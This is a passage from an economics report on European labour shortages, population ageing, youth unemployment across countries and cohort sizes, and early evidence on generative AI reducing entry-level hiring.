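Countries without a labour shortage can also adopt robots. Firms installed about 381,000 robots worldwide in 2017, and more than 80% came from Germany and Japan, two of the countries with the oldest populations. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation does not lower wages in a country that adopts it because workers are scarce, but importing the same robots can reduce both pay and jobs in a country that still has plenty of workers. Bachmann and colleagues found that young people in countries with medium labour costs, including Portugal, mostly gained, although southern Europe's high youth unemployment might suggest that they would lose out.

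Robots probably replaced scarce workers in some ageing industries and closed entry-level factory jobs in Germany, while in countries with lower wages they tended to make young people's jobs safer. None of these effects was large enough to determine what happened in the labour market as a whole. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, Germany's 51 points of ageing would bring about eight more robots per thousand industrial workers. At 1.7 jobs each, those robots would do the work of 14 people per thousand industrial workers, while Germany's working-age population is due to fall by around 80 per thousand by 2036.

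## The shortages that did appear, and why unemployment remained beside them

From 2021 to 2023, the forecasters seemed to have been right. The European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe (ESDE) 2023* (2023) reports that 2.9% of posts in the EU were vacant in 2022, the highest rate since the figures began in 2008. The rate had been 1.2% in 2012 and 2.2% in 2019. In the Commission's survey in 2022, about 31% of service firms, 33% of construction firms and 28% of industrial firms said a lack of workers was limiting their output. The share in services was 13 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

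The euro area's quarterly job vacancy rate peaked at 3.1% in spring 2022 (Eurostat, *Euro area job vacancy rate at 3.1%*, 2022). It later fell to 2.4% (Eurostat, *Euro area job vacancy rate at 2.4%*, 2025) and then to 2.1% (Eurostat, *Euro area job vacancy rate at 2.1%*, 2026).

| Vacancy rate | Euro area | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2022 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| First quarter 2024 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
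| First quarter 2025 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

A third of the vacancies had disappeared within four years, although Germany's retirements were still rising towards their peak. Vacancy rates also fell across a range of EU industries between 2022 and mid-2026, from 4.0% to 2.8% in construction, from 4.2% to 2.5% in hotels and restaurants, and from 2.3% to 1.5% in manufacturing.

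### The Beveridge curve

Vacancies can be high because employers want many workers, or because employers and jobseekers have trouble finding each other. Economists try to tell these causes apart with the Beveridge curve, which plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. Vacancies rise and unemployment falls in a boom, and the reverse happens in a recession, so the points for different years form a downward-sloping line. If matching gets worse, vacancies and unemployment rise together and the line shifts outwards.

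A common simplification of how people find jobs is

hires per month = matching efficiency × √(unemployed people × vacancies)

Suppose 10,000 people in a country lose their jobs every month. Unemployment is then stable only if employers hire 10,000 unemployed people a month, which can happen in very different ways:

| | Matching efficiency | Unemployed | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 0.2 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
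| Strong demand | 0.2 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Weak demand and poor matching | 0.1 | 200,000 | 50,000 |

The last two rows have the same number of vacancies, but only in the last would an employer struggle to get applicants of any kind.

Europe in 2022 looked like the second row. The European Commission calculated in its autumn 2023 analysis that the number of unemployed people per vacancy had fallen from nine in early 2015 to fewer than three in early 2023. After some odd movements during the pandemic, the EU returned to its old Beveridge curve, whereas after the financial crisis the curve had shifted outwards. Shortages were also spread unusually evenly across industry, services and construction. If mismatch between sectors had been the main problem, some sectors would probably have had severe shortages while others had more workers than they needed.

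However, the curve alone cannot distinguish a retirement wave from a boom. If many people retire and employers want to replace them, vacancies rise and unemployment falls, just as in a boom. Telling the two apart requires looking at the labour force itself.

### Reopening, cheap labour and retirement

The EU's labour force was more than 1% larger in mid-2023 than before the pandemic. The number of jobs, filled and vacant, had grown even faster, so the Commission concluded that the labour market was tight mainly because demand for workers had risen.

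The first part of that rise is easy to explain, because restaurants, airports and shops reopened at almost the same time and all needed staff. It is less obvious why employers were still short of workers in 2023, when the economy had slowed. The Commission checked how unusual this was with a rule estimated from the years 1995 to 2007:

change in unemployment rate = 0.19 − 0.23 × economic growth in per cent

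With growth of 3.5% in 2022, the rule predicted that unemployment would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. It fell by 0.9 points, so growth accounts for about two thirds of the fall, and the unexplained part was smaller than in the recovery of 2013 to 2019. In the first half of 2023, unemployment fell by 0.2 points when the rule predicted no change.

The Commission offered several possible explanations for the remainder, including labour hoarding and pay that had lagged behind prices. Online recruitment had also made it cheaper to advertise a post just to see who applied. Average hours in early 2023 were 1.4% below their level four years earlier, and shortages had increased more in countries where hours had fallen most. But average hours had been declining for many years before record shortages were reported, and total hours worked were at a record high.

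Then there is retirement. The Commission's finding that shortages grew most in the fastest-ageing countries gives it some support. A rough calculation suggests how much it could have contributed directly:

vacancy rate ≈ share of posts that fall vacant each year × years each post stays vacant

If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Suppose a retirement wave raises this to 3%, each retirement leads to two vacancies because employers hire from one another, and each post stays empty for three months. The vacancy rate would rise by 0.5% × 2 × 0.25, or 0.25 percentage points. The actual rate rose by 1.2 points between 2020 and 2022. Retirements could account for more of this rise if employers took much longer to replace experienced people, but they would not explain why vacancies then fell.

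Retirements may have contributed to a more gradual rise in vacancies. The EU's vacancy rate in mid-2026 was far above its 2012 level, even after several years of poor growth. Some of that difference reflects the recovery from the euro crisis, and some could well be due to ageing.

### The jobs employers could not fill

Another chapter of the European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe 2023* (2023) identified industries with lasting shortages, where employers in more than ten countries had reported substantial shortages in at least a third of all quarters over ten years. Specialised building work, such as plumbing and electrical installation, met this threshold in the most countries (19), followed by computer programming and the construction of buildings (17 each) and land transport (15). The employer survey does not cover health and social care, but vacancy figures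 showed shortages there too.

These industries were short of workers for different reasons. Employment in computer programming had grown by 79% since 2012, so the industry mostly needed people to fill new jobs rather than replace retirees. In textiles, employers in 13 countries reported lasting shortages even though employment had shrunk by 8%. That fits the forecast of shortages caused by retirement much better, though low pay would produce the same pattern.

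The 2024 survey by EURES, the network of European public employment services, also found severe shortages of workers including welders, nurses, cooks and electricians, according to CDE Almería's *Gaps on the European labour market 2024 continue to increase*. Cyprus Mail's *Tech and science roles see drop in job vacancies manufacturing sees rise* (2026) reports that 5.1% of posts for database and network specialists were vacant in 2023, more than twice the average, although that rate had come down.

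The European Labour Authority, an EU agency, published the next edition of the survey as *Report on labour shortages and surpluses 2025* (Fischer-Barnicol, Lechtenfeld and colleagues, 2026). It lists 2,617 shortages and 2,177 surpluses. The shortages are most common among professionals, skilled trades and machine operators, and the surpluses among clerks and people in elementary jobs. These counts are a poor guide to how many posts are empty, because a national office can list an occupation whether it lacks ten people or ten thousand. Romania and Bulgaria were among the five countries that listed the most shortage occupations in 2024, but they have some of the lowest vacancy rates in the EU.

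Employers often blame labour shortages on a lack of skills. The Commission tested this with a 2019 survey of companies and found that firms with trouble keeping their staff were 14 percentage points more likely to report great difficulty in finding people with the right skills. Its strongest indicator of how much skill a firm needed changed that likelihood by only about 3 points. Firms with uncompetitive pay or bad management may therefore be calling a retention problem a skills shortage.

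Under the formula above, a care home that loses 30% of its staff a year and takes three months to fill each post has a vacancy rate of about 7.5%. Halving the number who leave would halve that rate, even with no more trained carers in the country. The survey result is only a correlation, though. Where other jobs are plentiful, staff leave more often and replacements are harder to find, so a shortage of workers could itself cause both difficulties.

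### What happened to pay

A shortage of workers should push up pay, but the Commission found that average pay in the EU, adjusted for the prices firms received, was about 1% lower in 2023 than in 2019. In Germany, real wages fell by 7.2% between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2023, according to IP Quarterly's *Why Low Unemployment Is Causing Big Problems for Europe* (2024).

These are averages for all workers, and nurses or electricians may have done better. But to keep their real pay from falling while the German average fell by 7.2%, their wages would have had to rise nearly 8% relative to the average. Börschlein and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of vacancies per jobseeker in Germany raises wages by less than 1%, so scarcity alone is unlikely to have achieved this. Real pay probably fell in many shortage occupations too, except where governments or unions pushed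 it up.

The shortage was still real by the usual definition, because employers wanted more workers at the lower real wage than were available. A shortage of this kind should fade as pay catches up, and vacancies did fall.

Some on the left hoped that a shrinking workforce would strengthen workers' bargaining power. An essay in Green European Journal argues that it should, and that care, with its low pay and growing need for staff, is a promising place for unions to recruit. That may still happen, but in the tightest labour market Europe had recorded, inflation exceeded any wage gains from stronger bargaining power.

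### Do retirements keep German and French unemployment low?

Germany's economy stagnated from 2018 onwards, yet unemployment stayed around half its 2005 level. In IP Quarterly, Joseph de Weck attributes much of this to retiring baby boomers. The working-age share of Germany's population fell from 65.3% in 2017 to 63.8% in 2022, and France's fell from 62.3% to 61.5%. De Weck thinks President Macron's labour market reforms get too much credit for lower unemployment in France.

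The working-age share of a population can fall while the number of working-age people grows. As IAB-Forum's figures showed, Germany's working-age population grew between 2017 and 2024, yet unemployment stayed low. De Weck could reply that it would have grown even more without the retirements, but concluding that the extra people would have been unemployed requires the lump-of-labour assumption.

His account of how firms shrink is better supported. Volkswagen announced in late 2023 that it would not replace retiring workers in Germany, and its head of human resources called the demographic curve an advantage. A plant that has 1,000 workers and needs 900 can make the reduction in just over three years if 30 people retire annually, and in under two years if 60 do. It doesn't have to dismiss anyone, and the retirees don't count as unemployed, though the young people it would have hired might.

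More recent figures fit this account in Germany but not in France. German employment fell for the fifth quarter in a row in spring 2026 (Joaquim, *Eurozone Employment Inches Up as Expected*, 2026), but unemployment, on the EU's definition, rose only from 3.8% to 4.0% in the year to July (Eurostat, *Euro area unemployment at 6.4%*, 2026). Many of those who left work must also have left the labour force, most likely because they retired. In France, where large cohorts were also retiring, unemployment rose from 7.7% to 8.3% over the same year. Retirements can soften a downturn, but they evidently do not prevent it from raising unemployment. The European Commission expects the euro area's rate to rise slightly to 6.6% in 2028, close to the peak of Germany's retirement wave (*Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation*, 2026).

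### Empty posts beside people without work

The simplest reason why vacancies and unemployment coexist is distance.

| | Vacancy rate, spring 2022 | Vacancy rate, spring 2026 | Unemployment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Germany | 4.5% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Austria | 4.8% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Poland | 1.2% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Spain | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10.0% |

These rates imply roughly two unemployed people for each vacancy in Germany and at least twelve in Spain. According to EURES's *What the latest data reveals about labour market imbalances across Europe* (2026), considerably more people could move to where the jobs are. But distance cannot fully explain why vacancies and unemployment coexist, because Austria has many vacancies and fairly high unemployment.

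The unemployed are also only some of the people who could work more. Labour market slack includes them, people who want longer hours, and people who would like a job but are not looking or cannot start soon. In spring 2026, slack was 11.0% of an extended labour force that includes all these groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU employment edges up, but 11% still face unmet work needs* (2026). At the same time, 76.4% of people aged 20 to 64 had a job.

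Nursing shows how so many people can fail to fill a much smaller number of posts. A nurse trained in Spain can have her qualification recognised in Germany under EU rules, but she still has to learn enough German to talk to patients and doctors. A nurse from outside the EU may need further training or an exam first. An unemployed office clerk would need about three years of training. Take an invented German district with 50 vacancies for nurses:

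| Unemployed people in the district who | Number |
|---|---|
| are looking for any job | 2,000 |
| trained as nurses, in Germany or abroad | 60 |
| also have a recognised qualification and enough German | 40 |
| also can get to the hospital for an early shift | 30 |
| also accept nights and weekends at the pay offered | 15 |

The hospital hires 15 people and still has 35 vacancies, while 1,985 people in the district are out of work. If ten more of its nurses retire, it has 45 vacancies, and unemployment does not change.

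The remedy depends on the row. Language courses and faster recognition could bring in up to 20 people, a bus at five in the morning could bring in 10, and better pay or rosters could bring in 15. Better conditions might also attract trained nurses who are missing from the table because they have moved to other work.

### A projection to 2060

*Projecting Labour Market Imbalances and Skill Mismatch Under Demographic Change* (Marois, Potančoková and colleagues, 2025) calculates how such mismatches could develop across the EU. Its model follows simulated individuals from 2020 to 2060 as they are born, migrate, go to school, enter and leave the labour force and die. It then assigns each worker to a high-, medium- or low-skilled job or to unemployment, using probabilities based on the EU's labour force survey.

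For employers' demand, the paper assumes that jobs per inhabitant stay at each country's 2010 to 2019 average and that the shift towards high-skilled jobs continues. It also tests what would happen if automation gradually cut the number of jobs employers want to fill by 15%. The last column below is approximate because it applies that cut and the resulting 4% vacancy rate to the paper's main figures.

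| Millions | 2020 | 2060 | 2060 with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, filled and vacant | 206.5 | 197.8 | 168 |
| Labour force | 207.3 | 172.7 | 173 |
| People in work | 193.4 | 167.7 | 161 |
| Vacancies | 13.1 | 30.1 | 7 |
| Unemployed | 13.9 | 5.0 | 11 |

Without automation, the vacancy rate would rise from 6% to 15%. It would reach 39% in low-skilled jobs and 21% in medium-skilled ones, but only 8% in high-skilled ones, because young Europeans are increasingly well educated. About 30 million people would be unemployed or in jobs below their level of education.

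Marois and colleagues' own totals suggest a general shortage of labour, although they describe the problem as a mismatch. If all five million unemployed people found work in 2060, 25 million vacancies would remain. Moving overqualified workers into jobs that match their skills would not reduce that total, since a graduate who leaves a warehouse for an engineering post fills one vacancy and opens another.

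The total itself is uncertain. The model starts with a vacancy rate of 6% in 2020, when Eurostat's was 1.7%, because it uses a much wider estimate of job openings. As in the Prognos method, pay does not respond to labour shortages. A modest change in the assumed number of jobs per inhabitant changes labour demand by 6%, or about 12 million jobs, but hardly changes the number of people in work, so this assumption alone could add or remove about a third of the vacancies.

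The model is more useful for comparing policies. Raising immigration by half barely changes the vacancy rate, because every immigrant in the model also adds to demand. More education fills high-skilled posts but leaves more of the others vacant. If people over 50 were as likely to work as Swedes are now, the vacancy rate would fall from 15% to 12%, but the numbers of unemployed and overqualified people would not change notably.

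Only automation brings the rate down sharply, and it also substantially increases the share of workers who are unemployed or overqualified. Of the roughly 30 million jobs it removes, about 23 million would have been vacant and six or seven million would have been filled. This happens because the model reduces demand for labour in general, including in the high-skilled jobs graduates hope for. If employers automated only the posts they could not fill, the vacancies would disappear without anyone losing their job.

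## Why youth unemployment stays high in small generations

In 2022 and 2023, when European employers were complaining most about labour shortages, about one in seven young people in the EU's labour force was still unemployed. That was the lowest youth unemployment rate this century. The rate had been close to 20% in the early 2000s and about 16% in 2008, and it peaked at around 24% in 2013, after the financial crisis and the euro crisis. Recovery was slow, and the euro area's rate was still 20.7% in October 2016, according to RTTNews' *Eurozone Jobless Rate Lowest Since Mid-2009*.

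The EU's youth unemployment rate has slowly risen again since 2023. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) puts it at 15.9% in October 2026, with 3.1 million people under 25 unemployed. The youth rate is three times the rate among people aged 25 to 74, according to Euronews' *Best and worst places in Europe for young people to find a job* (2026).

| October 2026 | Youth unemployment rate | Overall rate | Youth rate divided by overall rate |
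|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.6% | 4.1% | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 9.2% | 4.0% | 2.3 |
| Malta (September) | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| EU | 15.9% | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| Italy | 21.8% | 6.5% | 3.4 |
| Sweden | 23.2% | 8.6% | 2.7 |
| Spain | 23.3% | 10.3% | 2.3 |
| Finland | 24.4% | 10.5% | 2.3 |

Eurostat smooths the Finnish series, so its figure is lower than the 26.1% reported by Finland's own statistics office. The order of countries changes little from year to year. In April 2025, too, Germany, Malta and the Netherlands had the lowest rates and Spain and Sweden the highest, according to Destatis' *Germany has the lowest youth unemployment in the EU* (2025).

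### Students who look for work

Spain and Sweden have almost the same youth unemployment rate but differ widely on the other two measures. The ratios below are Eurostat's counts of unemployed people divided by approximate populations, and the NEET rates are rounded.

| | Youth unemployment rate | Youth unemployment ratio | NEET rate, ages 15–29, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.6% | about 4% | about 9% |
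| Spain | 23.3% | about 9% | about 12% |
| Sweden | 23.2% | about 14% | about 6% |

Sweden does much worse than Spain on the unemployment ratio but much better on the NEET rate, where it also does better than Germany. The rankings differ because roughly half of Sweden's young unemployed are full-time students, whom the NEET rate excludes. A 17-year-old in Malmö who has applied for a Saturday job in a supermarket counts as unemployed, just like a 23-year-old in Seville who left school years ago. Spanish students are less likely to look for work while they study, so most of them aren't counted as unemployed. Student jobseekers also partly explain Finland's high figures.

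If half of Sweden's 167,000 young unemployed stopped looking for student jobs, its youth unemployment rate would fall from 23% to about 13%. That figure is too low, because students who found jobs are still counted as employed. But a good part of Nordic youth unemployment clearly consists of full-time students who need money for rent or spending.

### Would a smaller generation find work more easily?

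Economists call the traditional theory cohort crowding. Richard Easterlin, an American economist, argued in 1961 that people in large generations do worse at work because the number of jobs adjusts less readily than the number of people who want one, so a small generation should do better. *The "Youth Problem"*, an American paper about the baby boomers, contrasts this with problems that come simply from being young. Every new cohort, however small, faces those problems until it grows out of them.

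Robert Shimer, another American economist, proposed nearly the opposite. Young people often start in jobs that don't suit them, so they are willing to move. Where many young people live, employers have a better chance of finding someone suitable who will take a job, so they create more jobs, perhaps more than the additional young people need. They create fewer where most workers are older and settled.

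The disagreement is about what employers do when a generation shrinks. Suppose 1,000 young people in a region want work and 900 of them have it, and in the next generation only 800 want work.

| Employers' response | Jobs for young people | Unemployed | Youth unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generation shrinks | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| They cut a few jobs | 760 | 40 | 5% |
| They cut jobs in proportion | 720 | 80 | 10% |
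| They cut more than in proportion | 680 | 120 | 15% |

Crowding theory predicts the second row and Shimer's theory the last.

### Fifteen countries, 1970 to 1994

Korenman and Neumark (2000), in *Cohort Crowding and Youth Labor Markets*, tested the crowding theory on 15 rich countries, 11 of them in Europe. At first sight, the theory fails badly. Finland had 51 people aged 15 to 24 for every 100 aged 25 to 54 in 1970, and only 28 in 1994. Most of the other countries also had relatively fewer young people by the end of the period. Yet the average youth unemployment rate in the 11 European countries rose from 4.2% to 20.6%.

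Unemployment among adults had risen as well, from 1.6% to 9.7%, so Korenman and Neumark separated the two influences. In simplified form, and for small changes, their equation is

% change in youth unemployment rate = *a* × % change in relative size of young generation + *b* × % change in adult unemployment rate

It also allows for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect all of them in the same year. Young people may move to countries with plenty of jobs, which would make being in a large generation seem to improve job prospects, so Korenman and Neumark used past births to predict each generation's size. They estimated *a* at about 0.5 and *b* at about 0.7.

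For a country with a youth unemployment rate of 20%, those estimates imply the following:

| Change | New youth unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| The young generation becomes 10% smaller | 19% |
| The young generation halves | 14% |
| Adult unemployment halves | 12% |

The size of a young generation takes decades to halve, while adult unemployment can double or halve in a few years. In Finland, the relative size of the young generation fell by 45%, which should have cut youth unemployment by about a quarter, but the severe recession of the early 1990s easily outweighed that effect.

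Korenman and Neumark's estimate of *a* ranges from below 0.2 to 1.1, depending on how they set up the calculation. They also found that the benefit of a small generation shrinks when adult unemployment is high. At twice the typical adult rate, *a* falls from about 0.6 to 0.35.

Generation size had hardly any effect on the share of young people with a job, which is a bigger problem for the theory. If fewer are unemployed but no more are employed, the others must have left the labour force, perhaps to study. The margin of error allows for a modest gain in employment, but a lower unemployment rate in a small generation does not prove that a larger share of its members are working.

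A large generation may face higher unemployment where wages are set centrally, and lower pay where wages can adjust. Korenman and Neumark found that youth unemployment responded about four times as strongly to generation size in countries with highly centralised wage bargaining (Finland, Germany, Norway and Sweden) as in countries with little centralisation, though they say this comparison is statistically weak. Moffat and Roth, in *The cohort size-wage relationship in Europe*, found that between 2004 and 2010 young men with secondary education earned less if they belonged to a larger generation. If the bargaining comparison is right, small generations should have reduced youth unemployment most in Finland and Sweden, but both now have some of the highest youth unemployment in the EU.

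### American states and the opposite answer

Shimer (1999, final version 2001) compared American states from 1978 to 1996 in *The Impact of Young Workers on the Aggregate Labor Market*. Like Korenman and Neumark, he used past birth rates to rule out the effects of migration. When the share of young people in a state's working-age population rose by 1% relative to other states, youth unemployment fell by about 1% and unemployment among older workers by more than 2%. Factories in states with younger populations also created and cut more jobs, as his theory predicts.

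The two studies contradict each other less than it seems. Suppose youth unemployment is 15% and adult unemployment 5%, and the young generation grows by 10%. On Shimer's estimates, the youth rate falls to 13.6% and the adult rate to 4.1%, so the youth rate rises from 3.0 to 3.3 times the adult rate. Korenman and Neumark compare young people with adults, so they would count this as crowding, even though youth unemployment fell. However, they still found higher youth unemployment in large generations when they used economic growth in place of adult unemployment, and Shimer could not find his own pattern in their 15 countries.

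Shimer's estimates are also too large to apply to a whole country. They imply that the arrival of the baby boomers should have halved unemployment among adults in the United States, but no such fall occurred. He attributes the size of his estimates to how easily investment moves between states. A firm can choose Utah over Vermont because Utah has more young people, but this adds little to the number of jobs in the country. Europe's young generations have shrunk nearly everywhere, so employers have few younger regions to move to.

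Later data have weakened the American result further. Foote (2007), in *Space and Time in Macroeconomic Panel Data*, extended the period to 2005 and found that the correlation essentially disappeared. Neighbouring states tend to boom and slump together, so 50 states provide much less evidence than 50 independent cases would. *The Impact of the Age Distribution on Unemployment* (2022), which uses nearly two decades of additional data, finds that large young cohorts raise unemployment.

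### German regions

Between 1978 and 2009, the share of people aged 15 to 24 in the working-age population fell by almost nine percentage points in rural Emsland, in north-western Germany, but by about five in Frankfurt. *Do small labor market entry cohorts reduce unemployment?* (Garloff, Pohl and Schanne, 2013) used such differences to test the theories in 108 West German labour market regions from 1993 to 2009.

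Where the youth share was 10% smaller, overall unemployment was about 2.4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the youth share from the number of children living in the region 15 years earlier raised the estimate to about 12%, which was clearly statistically significant. At the average unemployment rate of 8.7%, these estimates correspond to reductions of 0.2 and about 1 percentage point.

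Garloff and colleagues attribute the difference to migration. Young people leave regions with few jobs for regions with many, which evens out unemployment between regions and hides part of the benefit of a small generation. The larger estimate may be more accurate for Germany as a whole, since a move from Emsland to Frankfurt doesn't change the number of young people in the country. But a comparison of regions can't detect anything that affects all of them at once.

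Some of the gain comes from the change in age structure alone. Young people are unemployed more often than others, so a country with a smaller share of them has a lower average unemployment rate even if nobody's chances of finding work improve. Garloff and colleagues calculate that this effect lowered German unemployment by 0.22 percentage points between 1991 and 2009.

They had regional figures for youth employment but not for youth unemployment. A 10% smaller youth share raised the proportion of 15- to 24-year-olds with a job by about 13%, a much larger increase than among people aged 25 to 49. This is the best evidence that a small generation helps its own members, and it conflicts with the near-zero effect that Korenman and Neumark found across countries.

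Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is mixed. Roth and Moffat (2014), in *Cohort size and youth unemployment in Europe*, found that people in larger cohorts were more likely to be unemployed. In *Cohort size and youth labour-market outcomes in Europe*, a study of 49 regions from 2005 to 2012, they found this only at ages 18 to 22. Slightly older people did better in large cohorts, and in southern Europe every age group did. Garloff and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Skans in which young people also gained from being in a large cohort. The southern European result comes from years dominated by one deep crisis, so it may not hold in normal times.

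Taken together, the tests indicate that young people probably benefit slightly from being in a small generation, at least in Germany. They provide no evidence that a scarcity of young workers alone would bring youth unemployment down to the adult level.

### Why beginners lose most in a recession

Young people have higher unemployment than adults even in good times. Equitable Growth's *Youth unemployment, finding a career, and labor market churn* describes an American study that attributes the gap to the search for the right career. People who are still trying out occupations change jobs more often, and some are unemployed between jobs.

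Recessions hit young people hardest because school-leavers depend entirely on hiring, which falls much more than employment does. A company with 1,000 posts that loses 80 people a year to other jobs and retirement will hire 100 people if it grows by 2%, but only 60 if it shrinks by 2%. Employment is about 4% lower in the second case, while hiring is 40% lower. Delayed retirement cuts openings further, at least for a time.

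Spain shows how employment contracts can add to youth unemployment. Its population aged 15 to 24 was roughly a quarter smaller in 2013 than in the mid-1990s, a decline that Korenman and Neumark had expected to help young people find work. Youth unemployment still reached about 55%. Most young employees had temporary contracts, which firms could let expire. Under the rules in force since 2012, an employer who unfairly dismisses a permanent worker after 15 years owes 33 days' pay per year of service, or 495 days' pay. Ending a one-year temporary contract costs 12 days' pay, so a firm that has to cut staff will nearly always let the temporary worker go.

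Spain restricted temporary contracts in a reform that took full effect in 2022, and its youth unemployment rate has since fallen to 23.3%. The economy also grew quickly in those years, so the reform doesn't account for the whole fall. Many of the new permanent contracts are for seasonal work and leave people without pay for part of the year.

Korenman and Neumark mention the apprenticeship system as the usual explanation for Germany's low youth unemployment relative to adults. An apprentice signs a contract with an employer for two to three and a half years and attends a vocational school part of the time. The firm pays much less than a skilled wage and gets to know the apprentice before deciding whether to offer a regular job. About three quarters of apprentices stay on afterwards.

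Apprenticeships also lower the rate statistically, because apprentices count as employed while pupils at full-time vocational schools do not. Eurostat's figures imply a German youth labour force of about 4.5 million. If one million apprentices, for example, were excluded from that total, the same 343,000 unemployed would make the rate 9.8%, still less than half of Spain's. Apprenticeships do not protect young people from a weak economy, however. Germany had much the same system in 2005, when its youth unemployment rate was about 15%.

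In Sweden, most vocational training takes place in schools, so fewer young people have an employer who already knows them. Collective agreements set starting pay fairly high compared with average pay, which makes beginners expensive. When a firm cuts staff for lack of work, the law generally protects those who have been there longest. These conditions are especially hard for young people born abroad, some of whom arrived with little schooling.

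To make beginners cheaper to employ, Sweden halved the payroll tax on workers up to their mid-twenties between 2007 and 2009, from about 32% of pay to 16%. The economists Saez, Schoefer and Seim later compared eligible workers with people just too old to qualify. They found that employment in the younger group rose by two to three percentage points, while take-home pay did not change. The cost of employing beginners therefore matters, but halving the tax solved only a small part of the problem.

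### How much of the difference is demographic

The EU's youth unemployment rate fell by about ten percentage points between 2013 and 2023, while the number of young people fell by less than 10%. If *a* is 0.5, the smaller number of young people would have lowered the rate by about one point at most. At least nine tenths of the improvement therefore had other causes, chiefly the economic recovery.

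Demography explains even less of the differences between countries. Suppose Sweden's young generation were 30% larger than Germany's relative to the adult population, which is more than the actual difference. With *a* at 0.5, a generation of that size would raise Germany's youth unemployment rate from 7.6% to 8.7%, and with Korenman and Neumark's highest estimate, to 10.2%. Sweden's actual rate is 23.2%. Spain's young generation is about as small as Germany's relative to the adult population, so generation size explains almost none of the gap between their rates.

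The general state of the labour market explains much more. If unemployment in Germany rose to Spain's level, with *b* at 0.7, Germany's youth rate would rise to about 14.5%. Contracts, training and other national differences would have to account for the rest of the gap with Spain, almost nine points.

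## Generative AI and entry-level hiring in Europe

Young people have lost ground in the euro area's job market since 2023. Their unemployment rate was 2.1 times the overall rate in the first quarter of that year and 2.4 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to Chaloupka and Dias da Silva. Contracts and training help to explain why Spain has more youth unemployment than Germany, but they change too slowly to explain this shift. Over the same period, offices began to use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT (released in November 2022) that writes text or computer code on request. If employers now give AI the routine work they once gave beginners, retirements may open fewer jobs for young people than many hoped.

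The figures by industry fit this suspicion. Between early 2023 and early 2026, employment among people aged 15 to 24 fell by 18.6% in information and communication technology (ICT), 5.3% in professional services and 3.1% in finance. The suspicion is less consistent with the figures by age. Many graduates start work in their mid-twenties, yet unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 rose only from 8.9% to 9.0%, and their employment has recently been growing faster.

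### What a slow economy explains

Young people usually lose more than others when the economy slows, so Chaloupka and Dias da Silva estimated how much of the change a slow economy would have caused anyway. They used a version of Okun's law, a rule named after the American economist Arthur Okun that links jobs to output:

growth in employment = *a* + *b* × growth in output + *c* × growth in output last quarter + *d* × growth in employment last quarter + residual

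The parameters *a* to *d* were estimated from data since 2008. The terms before the residual are the prediction, and the residual is the strength or weakness that output does not explain.

Suppose *a* is −0.1, *b* is 0.4, *c* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5. Suppose also that output grew by 0.5% in both quarters and employment grew by 0.2% last quarter. Predicted growth is then −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3%. If youth employment falls by 0.2% instead, the residual is −0.5 percentage points.

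For young people as a whole, the residuals were strongly positive in 2022 and 2023, when employers hired more young people than output alone would explain. The residuals have been slightly negative since late 2024, which means youth employment has roughly followed the economy.

The prediction for each sector uses that sector's own output, so the ICT prediction already allows for weak demand for software. Young people's employment in ICT still fell well below it. Finance and professional services taken together are now close to their predictions, though professional services remain weak. Youth employment in industry has also recently fallen by more than output explains, and one would not expect chatbots to replace beginners in factories, so employment below the prediction can clearly have other causes.

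Small negative residuals can also add up if they persist, because each prediction includes the previous quarter's employment growth, which earlier residuals have already lowered. With *d* at 0.5, a residual of −0.5 points every quarter eventually lowers quarterly employment growth by one point.

Even so, ICT is too small an industry to account for much youth unemployment. If it employed 3% of young workers in 2023, for example, losing 18.6% of those jobs would cut total youth employment by less than 0.6%.

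### The American finding

Most national studies test a result from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how much of the work current AI could do or assist with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to generative AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is 19% (21 / 110). About half of the shortfall comes from job losses in the exposed occupations, and the rest comes from growth that happened only in the other occupations.

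Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rather than work through them with it, a pattern that is hard to explain without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results early indicators rather than proof. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 to 9 percentage points. A large official survey also shows a gap of only about 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero.

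*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a different official survey, which runs to September 2026. It finds that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind by roughly 12 or 13% once the comparison also allows for how older workers fared. But the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed, so the relative decline can look worse than it is.

### Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Britain

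Exposure scores measure what AI could do, not whether an employer uses it. Danish data can separate potential use from actual use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and accountants, and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay up to December 2024.

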